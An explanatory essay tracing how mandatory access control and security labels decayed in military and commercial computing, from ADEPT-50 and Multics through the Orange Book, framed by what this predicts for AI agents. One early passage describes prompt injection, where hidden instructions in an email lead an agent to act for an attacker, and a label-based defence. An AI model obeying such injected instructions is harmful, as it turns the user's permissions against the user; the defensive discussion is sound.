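# Why mandatory access control decays in practice and what that predicts for AI agents

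## How mandatory access control works and what decay means

Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules on who may read or change data, and the computer system enforces them on everyone, including the data's owners. The system relies on labels attached to files and running programs, which mark how confidential the contents are, how far they can be trusted, or both. The US defence community took up the idea in the 1960s, when few organisations could afford a separate computer for each level of secrecy and people with different clearances had to share one. Versions of it now protect the core of Android, iOS and Windows from malicious software, and in 2026 companies began to ship guardrails for AI agents based on the same principle. Many of the schemes in between gradually weakened without anyone formally abandoning them, though others have lasted.

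### Why file permissions are not enough

Ordinary file permissions are discretionary: the owner of a file decides who may open it. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, shows the weakness of this with an example. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a file. Dick copies the contents into a new file. Dick owns the copy, so he can let Harry read it, because the permissions on Tom's original don't apply to the copy.

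This can happen even if Dick is loyal. Suppose he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor runs with Dick's permissions, so when Dick opens PRIVATE, it can also make the copy and grant Harry access. A program that does a hidden job alongside a useful one is called a Trojan horse. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), a guide to military systems that hold several grades of secret, points out that word-processor macros can do the same thing. A macro is a small program inside a document, and it runs with the access rights of whoever opens the document.

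Mandatory control prevents this by tying the restriction to the information. A copy of PRIVATE carries a label at least as restrictive as the original's, and neither Dick nor any program working for him can remove it. In practice, systems use both kinds of control together. *Multics Security Model* (Tague and Margulies, 1985) describes how Multics, a time-sharing system that Honeywell sold, checked the owner's permission list and compared labels before giving a program access to a file. The owner could still refuse access to someone with the right clearance, but could not grant it to someone without that clearance.

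### The order on labels

A military label has two parts, a level and a set of categories. The usual levels are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in rising order. Categories stand for projects or subject areas, and a reader needs all the categories on a document as well as a high enough level. Writing a label as (L, C), with L the level and C the set of categories, the order is:

(L₁, C₁) ≤ (L₂, C₂) exactly when L₁ ≤ L₂ and C₁ ⊆ C₂.

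When this holds, the label on the right "dominates" the one on the left. With two categories, payroll and medical, the label (Top Secret, {payroll}) dominates (Secret, {payroll}). It does not dominate (Secret, {medical}), because a higher level cannot make up for a missing category, and (Secret, {medical}) does not dominate it either. The order is partial, meaning that some pairs of labels have no ranking.

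A program that merges information from two sources has to label the result. The rule takes the higher level and the union of the categories:

(L₁, C₁) ⊔ (L₂, C₂) = (max(L₁, L₂), C₁ ∪ C₂).

A report that draws on data labeled (Top Secret, {payroll}) and (Secret, {medical}) is labeled (Top Secret, {payroll, medical}), the least restrictive label that dominates both. The result's label can never be lower than either input's. The rule also ignores content, so if a program reads a medical file and writes a summary with nothing medical in it, the summary still carries the medical category. Most problems that labels develop over time start from these two properties.

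The number of possible labels doubles with each new category. Multics allowed eight levels and eighteen categories, giving 8 × 2¹⁸, or about 2.1 million, distinct labels. Real organisations have used far fewer. Sandhu reproduces a scheme from common military practice with four levels and eight categories, where only 21 of the 1,024 possible labels were in use. A large label space therefore isn't a problem unless the combining rule starts to fill it.

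### No read up, no write down

Bell and LaPadula began the mathematical treatment of these rules in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), a report for MITRE, a research contractor to the US Air Force. Their work led to a model with two rules. A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's ("no read up"), and may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's ("no write down").

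The ban on reading up carries over the rule for paper documents. The ban on writing down protects against Trojan horses. Say Tom and Dick have Secret clearances and Harry has none. If Dick runs Harry's editor at Secret, it can read the file PRIVATE, but any file it creates is Secret or higher, so Harry cannot open it. If Dick runs the editor at Unclassified, it can write files Harry can open but cannot read PRIVATE. Nobody has to inspect the editor or trust its author. The rules only separate one label from another, so they would not stop Harry if he were also cleared to Secret.

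The ban on writing to a lower level applies to programs, not people. Someone with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo, because the model assumes that people will keep secrets out of it. But they have to log in at Unclassified first, and they can't open their Secret files while they are there. This small nuisance recurs every time their work crosses a level.

Neither rule protects data from corruption. An Unclassified program may even write to a Secret file that it cannot read, and so damage it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which sets out what is now called the Biba model, after Kenneth Biba, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many kinds of harmless programs need to read it, but almost no one should be able to change it, because military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. A single confidentiality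 label cannot meet both requirements. Biba's solution was to add a separate integrity label and reverse the two rules for it. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to data no more trustworthy than itself.

| | A program may read a file only if | A program may write to a file only if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (confidentiality) | the program's label dominates the file's | the file's label dominates the program's |
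| Biba (integrity) | the file's label dominates the program's | the program's label dominates the file's |

The two pairs of rules are mathematically the same model, since reversing the order of the labels turns one pair into the other. If designers used the same label for both purposes, programs could read and write only at their own label, and no information would move between labels. Systems that provide both protections therefore give each file and program two labels.

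### What a working system needs besides the rules

The reference monitor applies the rules by checking every attempt by a program to reach data. MITRE's report requires that no access bypass the monitor, that no unauthorised party be able to alter it, and that its builders be able to prove it enforces the policy. The need for proof encourages designers to keep the monitor small and simple. The proof covers only the monitor, however, and the report concedes that its integrity rules protect data only to the extent that someone has assigned the levels properly.

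When a program needs to read something above its own label, a system with fixed labels refuses. The alternative is the high-water mark, which raises the program's label to cover everything it has read. The idea goes back to ADEPT-50, a military time-sharing system of the late 1960s. The high-water mark avoids many refusals when users read but causes others when they write. For example, a program that starts at (Secret, {payroll}) and opens one medical file can no longer write to its own (Secret, {payroll}) working files.

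Biba's 1977 report describes this problem in a "low-water mark" policy, which applies the same device to integrity. A program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Biba writes that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program can shut itself out of files it needs to modify, and the only remedy is to restart it. If file labels can drop too, he warns, careless programs will bring every program and file down to the lowest level that any of them has touched. Biba deduced these problems from the rules, which doesn't show how often they occur in real use.

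Some work cannot be done under the label rules. Military commanders wanted systems that turn highly classified intelligence into orders for combat units, whose radios could receive nothing above Secret. Every such order is a write down, which the rules forbid. According to Cryptosmith, developers installed privileged programs that bypassed the rules. A program with such an exemption is called a trusted subject. The safety of the whole system then depends partly on that program behaving correctly, which the label rules do not ensure.

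Declassification deliberately lowers a confidentiality label, and endorsement raises an integrity label because someone has vouched for the data. Multics let only privileged users or programs change a file's label. McLean (1987) argued that a model which never let labels change would be too restrictive, but also showed that security depends on how they change. His hypothetical "System Z" satisfies both Bell-LaPadula rules at every moment but protects nothing, because it lowers labels on request.

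### Four forms of decay

Decay here means the gap that opens over time between the written policy and what the system enforces. The system may come to restrict data that the policy would leave open, or allow what the policy forbids. Decay takes four main forms.

- Label creep is the build-up of restrictive labels through the combining rule. A reporting program reads one Secret file in January, and every report it writes from then on is Secret, down to the canteen menu.
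- Overclassification comes from a person or a default setting. An official marks a routine travel plan Secret because the last one was, or because nobody gets into trouble for marking too high.
- Policy complexity sets in when rules multiply and interact until no one can say reliably what they permit. An administrator adds a rule so that a web server can read a new folder, unaware that an older rule lets the server pass the contents on.
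- Weakened enforcement covers exemptions, relaxed settings and the off switch. An application fails under SELinux, a mandatory access control system for Linux, so the administrator selects permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them, and never changes it back.

Enforcement also weakens, less obviously, when an organisation runs a whole machine or network at a single level, known as system high. Everyone who uses it is cleared for everything on it, so the labels inside no longer make any difference.

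Excessive restriction can lead to weaker enforcement. In Cryptosmith's account of the military systems, a document created at a high level kept that level even after its author removed everything sensitive, so overclassified material piled up. Users needed a way to lower labels, and the privileged programs that bypassed the rules also met that need. The bypass showed that working systems did not fully rely on the mechanisms that had cost so much to build and check, and the defence community became even less interested in them.

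An exemption is not necessarily decay. If the written policy provides for a declassification officer who reviews documents and lowers their labels, the officer is carrying out the policy. Decay begins when exemptions go beyond the written policy or when the review becomes a formality.

Decay also differs from a technical break-in, in which an attacker defeats the mechanism, say by exploiting a bug in the reference monitor. A program might also leak secrets through a covert channel, for instance by using up memory in a pattern that a program at a lower level can detect. In decay, the mechanism enforces its configuration correctly, and the people who changed the configuration usually had the authority to do so. A third kind of failure comes from the policy itself. In 1984 the virus researcher Fred Cohen released a virus at the unclassified level of a Bell-LaPadula system, and it spread rapidly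 through every level above. The policy allows information to flow upwards, so the virus could spread without a bug or a loosened setting.

### Why designers turned to labels for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as file access, email or a web browser. Its context is the text the model can see, which includes the user's instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier output. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. Much like Dick's text editor, the agent is then using one person's permissions on behalf of another. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that without policy checks, every agent design it tested remained open to practical attacks of this kind. A defence based on labels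 does not require the model to recognise the attack. In FIDES, the system the paper introduces, messages and tool results carry labels, and software outside the model checks them before the agent may take any consequential action.

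## The first labelled military systems, 1967 to the mid-1980s

Early computers ran one program after another, and a military agency could protect a machine by locking it in a vault. Time-sharing changed this in the 1960s by letting many people use one computer at once from terminals in different buildings, with their programs and data together in its memory.

Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes two Air Force organisations that wanted people with different clearances to share a machine. The Military Airlift Command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passenger missions, but the same aircraft and crews occasionally flew classified ones. By 1970 the command wanted to handle the classified data on its new mainframes while people with no clearance continued to use them. The Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon had the more modest aim of letting programmers with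 Secret clearances write models that analysts would then apply to Top Secret data.

### Why the Ware and Anderson reports judged it hard

At a computing conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency warned that programs "must be considered to be hostile" (quoted in MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). Several machines then on the market stopped one program from overwriting another's memory but not from reading it. Peters thought a properly designed operating system would probably cost no more than 10 percent extra.

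That October the Defense Department set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research institute. In its classified report of February 1970, the task force proposed marking users, terminals, files and jobs with the levels already used for paper documents. The members saw that a job's label might have to change while the job ran, because a figure for a weapon's range could be more sensitive than the data used to calculate it. They also thought operating systems were too large and complex for anyone to test under every condition. Lipner reports that they concluded the technology of the day could not protect classified data on a machine open to uncleared users.

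Major Roger Schell of the Air Force felt that Ware's group had listed the problems and offered almost no solutions, so he commissioned a second study, reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the study's panel found that teams hired to break into existing systems had succeeded every time, and it expected little from patching the holes they found. It estimated the cost of doing without shared machines at $100 million a year for the Air Force alone.

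The panel proposed an $8 million research programme built on two of Schell's ideas, the reference monitor and the "security kernel". The kernel is a small core of the operating system that makes all the security checks. If it is correct, mistakes in the rest of the operating system cannot break the policy. The plan therefore depended on keeping the kernel small enough for people to examine completely.

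### ADEPT-50 and Multics

One labelled system, ADEPT-50, already existed by then. The System Development Corporation, a Rand spin-off, had built it in the late 1960s for an IBM mainframe, with money from the Pentagon's research agency. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) explains how it worked. When someone logged in, the system gave their session the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels, and only the categories both held. This fixed what the session could read. The system also recorded the highest level and every category among the files the session had opened since login. ADEPT-50 labelled each new file with this record, called the high-water mark.

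ADEPT-50 did not apply the high-water mark to existing files, so a Trojan horse could copy Secret text into an old Unclassified file. The later ban on writing down would have prevented this.

Several Pentagon offices installed ADEPT-50, and Landwehr reports that its users found the interface acceptable. But it never received approval to hold data above some of its users' clearances. Clark Weissman, who led the work, described it in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (1969), which opens with a notice that the Defense Department had not approved the system for classified information. An Air Force review the same year judged the risks too great. Projects that had planned to use ADEPT-50 wound down, which limited what anyone could learn about its labels in daily use.

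The Air Force turned next to Multics. The Data Service Center bought a version with labels and both of Bell and LaPadula's rules, which Honeywell had added. The center ran it with Top Secret data and users cleared only to Secret. This met the center's need but not the airlift command's, because everyone on the machine still held a clearance. Multics did not have a security kernel either. Schell arranged a project to rebuild it around one, but some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the funding had collapsed by 1976.

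### How labels creep

The high-water mark was meant to spare users from labelling every file by hand. Suppose a user with a Secret clearance and two categories, Crypto and Nuclear, runs a program. The system raises the program's label as it reads files and forbids it to write to files with lower labels.

1. The program opens a file labelled (Secret, {Crypto}) and takes on that label. Everything it now creates, including temporary working files, is (Secret, {Crypto}).
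2. It opens a second file, labelled (Secret, {Nuclear}). Neither label dominates the other, so the program moves to (Secret, {Crypto, Nuclear}).
3. Every file it creates from then on carries both categories, including one that uses only the nuclear data. A colleague who holds only Nuclear cannot read it.
4. The program can no longer update its own temporary files from step 1, because their label is now below its own. It may fail halfway through a task.
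5. Another program opens one of the new files and picks up both categories, on top of whatever it has already read.

The system has applied its rules correctly at each step, and reading something less sensitive does not undo any of those steps. Logging out helps only a little, because ADEPT-50 started a fresh mark at each login but the files kept their labels, and the next session to open one inherited its label.

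A constructed example gives an idea of the speed. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real system. Suppose there are ten categories, each file carries any given category with probability 0.1, and each reader holds any given category with probability 0.5, all independently. A program combines n files into one result. The result escapes a particular category only if all n files lack it, so it carries that category with probability

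q = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

A category keeps a reader out if the result carries it and the reader does not hold it, which happens with probability 0.5q. The reader has to get past all ten categories, so the expected share of readers who can open the result is

(1 − 0.5q)¹⁰.

| Files combined | Average number of categories on the result | Readers who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 37% |
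| 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 8.8 | 0.3% |

As more files are read, the share of people who can read the result approaches 0.1%, because only one reader in 1,024 holds all ten categories. The share should stay higher in real organisations, because people tend to hold the categories their work needs and files on one project tend to have the same categories. For example, a payroll program that reads only payroll files never picks up other categories. But whatever the probabilities, adding a file can never let more people read the result.

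Thomas Hinke and Marvin Schaefer met the same problem in the 1970s while designing a database for Multics. They considered extending the no-write-down rule to cover owners' permission lists as well as labels. A new file would then be open only to people who were on the list of every file its author had read. Landwehr reports that they advised against this because users would tend to end up writing files that no one else could read.

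Landwehr expected the high-water mark to leave files with higher labels than their contents warranted. Staff would then routinely lower labels, and a mistake or deliberate leak would be harder to notice among so many changes. His assessment of ADEPT-50 draws on conversations with Weissman and a colleague at the company that built it, so it is based on some experience, but he doesn't report how often labels rose too far or how often people lowered them. Researchers later tried to slow the rise by labelling smaller pieces of data, but the military systems of this period mostly relied on exemptions.

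### Why the trusted part grew

Fixed labels do not creep upward, but information still has to move to lower levels, for instance when intelligence becomes orders for combat units. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* explains that software could not easily decide what was safe to send. A word-processor file may still hold text that its author has deleted, and telling a sensitive sentence from a harmless one takes judgment. Someone had to decide, and a trusted subject had to carry out the decision.

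*Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (Bell, 1988) traces trusted subjects to MITRE's first prototype kernel, built for a DEC minicomputer. The prototype had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, but it showed that the ban on writing down was too simple for a working machine.

MacKenzie and Pottinger use printing to explain why. A print spooler collects documents from users and queues them for the printers. If it handles Top Secret documents, it must run at Top Secret. It then may not write to the queue for a Secret printer, even to pass on a document that was Secret to begin with. The designers could build a separate print path for every label, or exempt the spooler and rely on it never to mix documents. They usually chose the exemption. Backup programs and network interfaces needed exemptions for similar reasons.

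Each exemption enlarged the trusted computing base, which is all the parts of a system that must work correctly for the policy to hold. A mistake in the spooler could now leak a Top Secret document even if the kernel was perfect. Proving the system secure also required proofs about the spooler, the backup program and the network software, including how they would behave under attack.

Even the core of a system was slow to verify. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel for the Unix operating system before the work stopped. In 1973, SRI International began its Provably Secure Operating System, a full operating system rather than just a kernel. Seven years later, its developers wrote that the initials might better stand for "potentially secure operating system". These delays had several causes, including immature tools, so they can't be attributed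 to trusted subjects alone.

Designers tried to limit what an exemption allowed. In KSOS, a secure version of Unix then under development, a trusted function could be allowed to write down but still be forbidden to read up. This reduced the damage a faulty function could do, but someone still had to check the function.

Landwehr thought Bell and LaPadula's model did more harm by forbidding too much than by allowing too much. Builders could follow it strictly and lose functions their users needed, or keep those functions and "[rely] heavily on trusted processes". The model provided little guidance on which programs to trust.

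### The Military Message Experiment

Working officers faced this choice in a Navy-backed trial at the US Pacific commander's headquarters in Hawaii from May 1977 to September 1979. Slow delivery of military messages had worsened two crises in the late 1960s, over the American ships *Liberty* and *Pueblo*, and Congress had looked into the causes. *Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) reports that staff in the operations directorate used a program called SIGMA to receive and file messages, draft answers, circulate the drafts for approval and send them.

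SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system that could not have kept a determined attacker out, but its designers made it behave towards users as though it ran on a security kernel. The trial could therefore test whether people could get their work done under label rules, but not whether the protection would withstand an attack.

An early design allowed no trusted subjects, and nobody could lower the label of any file in the system. This broke the reply command, which filled in the addressees, subject and references from the original message. If the original was Secret and the reply was to be Confidential, copying those details was a write down, so the officer would have had to retype them. Early discussions with users showed that they would not accept this, so the designers added a trusted subject that could carry information down once the user had chosen a label for the reply.

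As a safeguard, the new design made the user press a special key to confirm whenever the trusted subject wrote data to a lower label. Anyone who moved text to a lower label also had to check that it contained nothing too sensitive. How often users had to do this depended on how much data each label covered. A Confidential message taken out of a Secret file needs downgrading if only the file has a label, but not if the message has its own. SIGMA protected every part of a received message at the level of the whole message, so an unclassified paragraph from a Secret message still needed a review.

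The reviews also affected how people labelled new messages. SIGMA required officers to label each draft before they began to write. It would have been easiest for them to start every draft at Top Secret and correct the label at the end, but most drafts would then have needed a time-consuming downgrade. None of the users found labelling first a problem. An officer who guessed too high had to go through the downgrade, which gave people a reason not to overclassify.

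In interviews at the end, most users called the controls tolerable, and only a few objected to reviewing text. Few understood what the controls were for, and many thought the confirmation key was an unnecessary bother. The key was meant to expose a program that was quietly lowering labels, but a user who doesn't know that is unlikely to question a request for confirmation. Wilson and colleagues argue that the key still helped, since a malicious program could release only as much as users confirmed. This limits how much leaks but does little to ensure that anyone looks at what is released.

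They offer several reasons for the poor understanding. The first group of trained users had moved to other posts before the system was fully working, and their replacements heard less about security. Everyone worked in a Top Secret area, where a mistake seemed less serious, and they trusted the computer to keep classified material under control. Staff in a mixed office might have paid more attention. On the other hand, full use lasted only from February to September 1979, a short time for judging how people treat a confirmation key after years of pressing it.

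In 1984 Carl Landwehr, Constance Heitmeyer and John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory published a different kind of model, written for message systems. They stated the security requirements in terms of messages and the roles of the people handling them, rather than starting from general rules about reading and writing and then exempting programs. Lowering a label required the role of downgrader. They expected users to leak less by accident if the rules were familiar from their work. But no one built a trustworthy system on the model, so its practical value remained an open question.

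### System Z and the rules for changing labels

A model with a downgrader must define who may lower a label. Bell and LaPadula did not do this in their general model, and McLean later showed how much depended on it.

McLean's first target was the Basic Security Theorem, which shows that if a system starts in a secure state and every action preserves the rules, all its later states are secure too. Many people took the theorem as a reason to trust the model. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, he pointed out that the same theorem holds for models that are obviously insecure. A model that permits reading up or writing down would also satisfy it, because the proof needs only a property that carries over from one state to the next, whether or not that property is sensible.

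System Z, which John McLean first presented in an online forum in 1986, obeys Bell and LaPadula's label rules. It starts in a secure state and has only one operation. When a program asks for access to a file, the system lowers every program and every file to the lowest label, records that the program has permission, and grants the access. Because all labels are now equal, nobody is reading up or writing down, so the new state is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition even though every user can get at every file.

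Some defenders replied that the model tacitly included "tranquility", the condition that labels stay fixed. McLean answered that the commonly cited version didn't state this condition. One of that version's sample rules changes a file's label, and he thought any practical model must allow such changes.

McLean's own fix was to define secure actions as well as secure states. A system may not change a label if the change would make a file off limits to someone who has it open. McLean admitted that this was still too lax, because a system could wait until a user had no files open, raise that user's clearance, and let them read whatever they liked. He suggested that a fuller account would need a security officer with authority over such changes, and might also need a separate definition of security for each kind of application.

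Bell replied that his model was an abstraction for analysing designs, and that he had never claimed it covered everything people mean by security. Nobody faults Newton's account of the planets for leaving out nuclear forces. Designers who dislike what System Z does can add a rule against it, and Bell described two. Under strong tranquility, a file's label never changes after the start. Under weak tranquility, it changes only when a subject authorised to request the change explicitly does so.

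Bell also gave a case where the customer wants System Z's behaviour. Forward observers are soldiers who carry their equipment close to the enemy, and they need a way to destroy the secrets on it if they are about to be captured. Their computer overwrites every file and then relabels all of them Unclassified. Bell wrote that many systems approved for running at system high had a function like this. A blanket ban on mass relabelling would have ruled out those systems.

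Both men accepted that a working system has to change labels. Once labels can change, the bans on reading up and writing down protect data only as well as the rule for changing labels does. In Bell's example, the relabelling is safe because the computer has overwritten the files first, but the model does not include the overwriting. If a bug skipped that step, the labels would still change and the secrets would remain in the files. Weak tranquility has a similar gap. It requires an authorised request but does not require anyone to check the contents, so an officer in Hawaii who pressed SIGMA's confirmation key without knowing what it was for would have satisfied it.

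## The Orange Book and the market that did not appear, 1983 to 2000

The argument over System Z mattered outside research because the US Defense Department had by then built Bell and LaPadula's rules into a purchasing standard. The department had spent the 1970s paying contractors to develop secure computers, but few of the projects had produced anything ready for daily work. Late in the decade Steve Walker, a Pentagon official who had funded much of the research, changed the strategy so that computer companies would add security to products they already sold and the government would grade the results.

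In 1981 the department opened a Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency to grade products, with Roger Schell as deputy director. The Center evaluated them free of charge and published a list of those that passed. Vendors could use the list in their advertising, and purchasing officers could cite it in contracts. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983) set out the grades. Most people called it the Orange Book, after its cover.

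### The classes from C1 to A1

Schaefer was the Center's chief scientist when it wrote the final version. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, he recalls a dispute over how to arrange the grades. One proposal from MITRE would have let developers choose which features and guarantees their products were graded on. Schell objected that purchasing officers could not compare technical designs, so they needed a single ordered scale. Schell won, and the Center labelled the classes in the style of bond ratings.

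| Class | What it adds to the class before | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | User logins, and file permissions that owners set | 1 |
| C2 | A record of what each person did, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Labels, with bans on reading up and writing down, for a defined set of programs and files | 28 |
| B2 | Labels on everything programs can reach, and a search for covert channels | 6 |
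| B3 | A protection core that meets the requirements for a reference monitor | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, checked mathematically against the policy | 4 |

The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions, as well as a few databases and network components. Products that failed to reach any class received a D.

Labels became compulsory at B1. A C2 system could record that Dick had opened PRIVATE, but a Trojan horse like Harry's text editor could still copy the file and give the copy away. An early draft would have weakened B1 by requiring labels without banning programs from writing data to files with lower labels. The final version restored the ban so that programmers would not have to write applications differently for B1 and B2. The Orange Book assumed that labels would soon be everywhere.

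The Center's staff called B1 "training wheels" for mandatory access control. They expected vendors to get their existing products through C2 quickly, add labels to reach B1, and then move on to B2 and above, the classes the staff thought really mattered. They also expected demand to motivate the vendors, because both companies and government agencies would want labels and pay for them.

### What vendors built

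By 1990, according to Lipner, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and the Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP), had passed at B2 or above. Three products had passed at B1, and vendors had completed twelve C2 evaluations, some for successive versions of the same product.

SCOMP came out of the project to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. Honeywell had planned it as a small machine to sit between Multics and its terminals. After the project collapsed, the company's government contracting arm finished the hardware and gave it a kernel and a Unix-like operating system. SCOMP became the first product to reach A1.

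Digital Equipment Corporation came close to a second success. Its VAX security kernel ran several virtual machines on one computer, each with its own security label, and users could switch between them with a few keystrokes. Neumann (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, reports that the kernel was most of the way through its A1 evaluation when Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, who had led the project, made the decision because he saw too few buyers. His history of the period therefore draws on direct knowledge of the sales prospects, but he is also explaining his own decision. IBM made a similar choice with its B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix for personal computers. It gave the system to Walker's new consulting company instead of continuing to sell it.

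In the late 1980s the Center set a lower target, with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 government policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of evaluations rose sharply in the following years. Most vendors were putting their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so an agency could hardly buy a commercial one that had not passed. The campaign worked because it asked only for features that vendors were willing to supply, which did not include labels.

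Labelled products did reach the market in the 1990s. Of the 76 evaluations up to 1998, 43 were for classes that required labels, although repeats inflate the figure. But B1 did not work as a first step towards higher assurance. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, tracked evaluations under the Orange Book and its successors from 1984 to 2006 and found that few products ever changed their level of assurance. Lipner writes that by 1990 it was evident that commercial customers did not require mandatory controls and would not use them. He had published a proposal for their commercial use in 1982, and later said he did not think anyone had ever done anything with it.

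### The cost of running a labelled system

Most applications needed changes to run under label rules, and some needed a rewrite. Few ordinary programs could handle losing access to a file halfway through a task, as happens when a label rises.

Even file names cause trouble. Suppose a user working at Secret creates a file called "agents", and a user working at Unclassified then tries to create a file with the same name. If the system blocks the second file, it reveals that a hidden file exists. If it allows the second file, any program that looks up files by name has to handle two files called "agents".

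In a database, the same problem can lead people into bad decisions. Suppose a Secret record assigns a cargo of missiles to a ship. A clerk without a clearance sees the ship listed as empty and tries to assign it another cargo. American practice was to enter a cover story at the lower level, such as a cargo of engine spares, which had to stay plausible as plans changed. British systems displayed "classified" instead. This was easier to build, but the clerk could then tell there was a secret, and staff tended to need the highest clearance to do their work.

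Neumann gives an example from SeaView, a project at SRI International to run a commercial Oracle database on top of a labelled system. Oracle's software kept data for all its users in one shared area of memory, where information could leak from one user to another. The developers had to give each user a separate area before they could continue.

Labelled systems also had unusual administrative tools and procedures, so an experienced Unix administrator needed a good deal of extra training to take one over. Many organisations installed the systems but left the label features unused, which in practice meant running at system high. This is the judgement of people who worked in the field, not a survey finding. Tom Van Vleck, who helped write the label features of Multics, says in Neumann's report that he never used a Multics with them switched on.

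The Center had trouble with its own labels. It ran a Multics machine called Dockmaster, where evaluators and vendors discussed products under evaluation, and labels kept each company's information separate. Managers who oversaw several evaluations wanted to check all the discussions in one session. Staff therefore created a category, "extend high", that included all the others, and modified the discussion software so that someone logged in with it could read everything. But anything a manager wrote in such a session carried the new category, so the people running a single evaluation could not read it.

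The managers' new label dominated all the others, so the arrangement did not break the ban on reading up, but it removed the separation between companies for a group of users who found it inconvenient. Neumann calls the arrangement "a terrible compromise", and Van Vleck thinks local changes like this one were probably against the rules. Schaefer adds that he could not persuade the Center's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use Dockmaster or any other commercial product on the Center's own list.

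### The RAF's stores system

Military logistics looked like a natural use for labels. Most supplies are ordinary, a few are highly secret, and one organisation has to track them all. In 1989 the Royal Air Force began work on the Logistics Information Technology System (LITS) to manage stores at its 80 bases. It had two levels, Restricted for things like jet fuel and boot polish, and Secret for special stores such as nuclear bombs.

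The designers built a separate database for each level instead of one labelled database for both. They joined the two with a pump, a device that lets data move from the lower level to the higher one but not back. The project lasted ten years, and its cost kept rising as the requirements changed, reaching £500 million.

One of those changes removed the justification for the design. After the Cold War the government relaxed its classification rules, and almost all the remaining Secret information turned out to be static. Much of it was documents such as operating manuals for nuclear bombs that the RAF no longer kept at its airbases. To save money, the RAF put the information on a CD and locked it in a safe.

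Large government computer projects often overrun, so the whole £500 million can't be attributed to the labels. But the case does show the risk of building a classification policy into an expensive system, because the policy changed within ten years and a safe could then handle the problem the system was solving.

### Separate networks in place of labels

The RAF's choice of two databases was part of a wider trend in military computing. As hardware became cheaper, agencies gave each level its own network of ordinary commercial machines and ran each network at system high. Someone who worked at two levels had two computers on the desk, often with a switch that let them share one keyboard and screen.

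Two kinds of device connect such networks. A data diode allows traffic in only one direction, usually upward. A guard inspects messages and passes or blocks each one, and sometimes lets approved material down to a lower network.

One-way traffic is hard to achieve because a sender needs confirmation that its data arrived. If the Secret side sends back acknowledgements, a Trojan horse there can leak information by varying their timing, with a short delay standing for 0 and a long one for 1. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed its Pump to limit this leak. It stores incoming messages in a buffer and partly randomises the timing of its acknowledgements, so that a signal hidden in the delays can carry data only very slowly.

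Guards gave the high-assurance products a lasting use. SCOMP and its successor ran mail guards and a system for planning US troop movements, and Lipner notes that an updated SCOMP was still on sale in 2014. By then it was the only surviving system of those built for the Orange Book's upper classes.

Smith worked on another guard, the Standard Mail Guard, which carried email between classified and less classified networks. It ran on LOCK, a system meant for A1 whose protection core took 211,000 hours of labour, or roughly a hundred person-years. The guard never finished its A1 evaluation, partly because the NSA was unwilling to pay for it. The agency deployed it anyway, and it was still in military command centres around 2007. Schell told Smith that the LOCK team must have misapplied the A1 process, because other projects had quite different figures. According to Smith, Schell had no documents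 to support this.

Separate networks keep the most important part of the old policy. A person without a Secret clearance cannot log in to the Secret network, and a Trojan horse inside it can send data out only through a guard. Applications such as word processors can run unchanged. The expensive checking can be confined to the guard, which has a narrow job and still uses labels to decide what data may pass.

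The agencies gave up mandatory control inside each network. A labelled machine could have kept the categories Crypto and Nuclear apart, but a network at system high relies on ordinary file permissions, which a Trojan horse can get around. US agencies relaxed the internal limits further after the attacks of September 2001 so that staff could share more, which helped Edward Snowden collect the secret documents he disclosed in 2013.

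Moving a document to a lower classification level still takes judgement. Some sites convert each document to a plain image before releasing it, which removes deleted text left in the file but not sensitive text visible on the page.

Connecting systems that each comply with the Defense Department's rule can also expose data the rule was meant to protect. The Department allowed a B3 system to hold data from Unclassified to Secret, or from Confidential to Top Secret, but did not trust B3 to separate Top Secret from Unclassified. Suppose an agency connects a B3 system holding Top Secret and Secret data to another holding Secret and Unclassified data. An attacker who defeats the first can move a Top Secret file down to Secret, then use the same methods on the second to move it to Unclassified.

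### Why so few customers wanted labels

Schaefer puts much of the blame on the evaluations. The Orange Book used some terms that its own writers turned out to understand differently, so evaluators had to settle each disputed point in a formal interpretation, which could take weeks, months or even years. The interpretations usually added requirements, which people came to call "criteria creep". A 1988 entry in the Dockmaster discussions defines "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Some vendors gave up when their hardware became obsolete before the evaluation ended.

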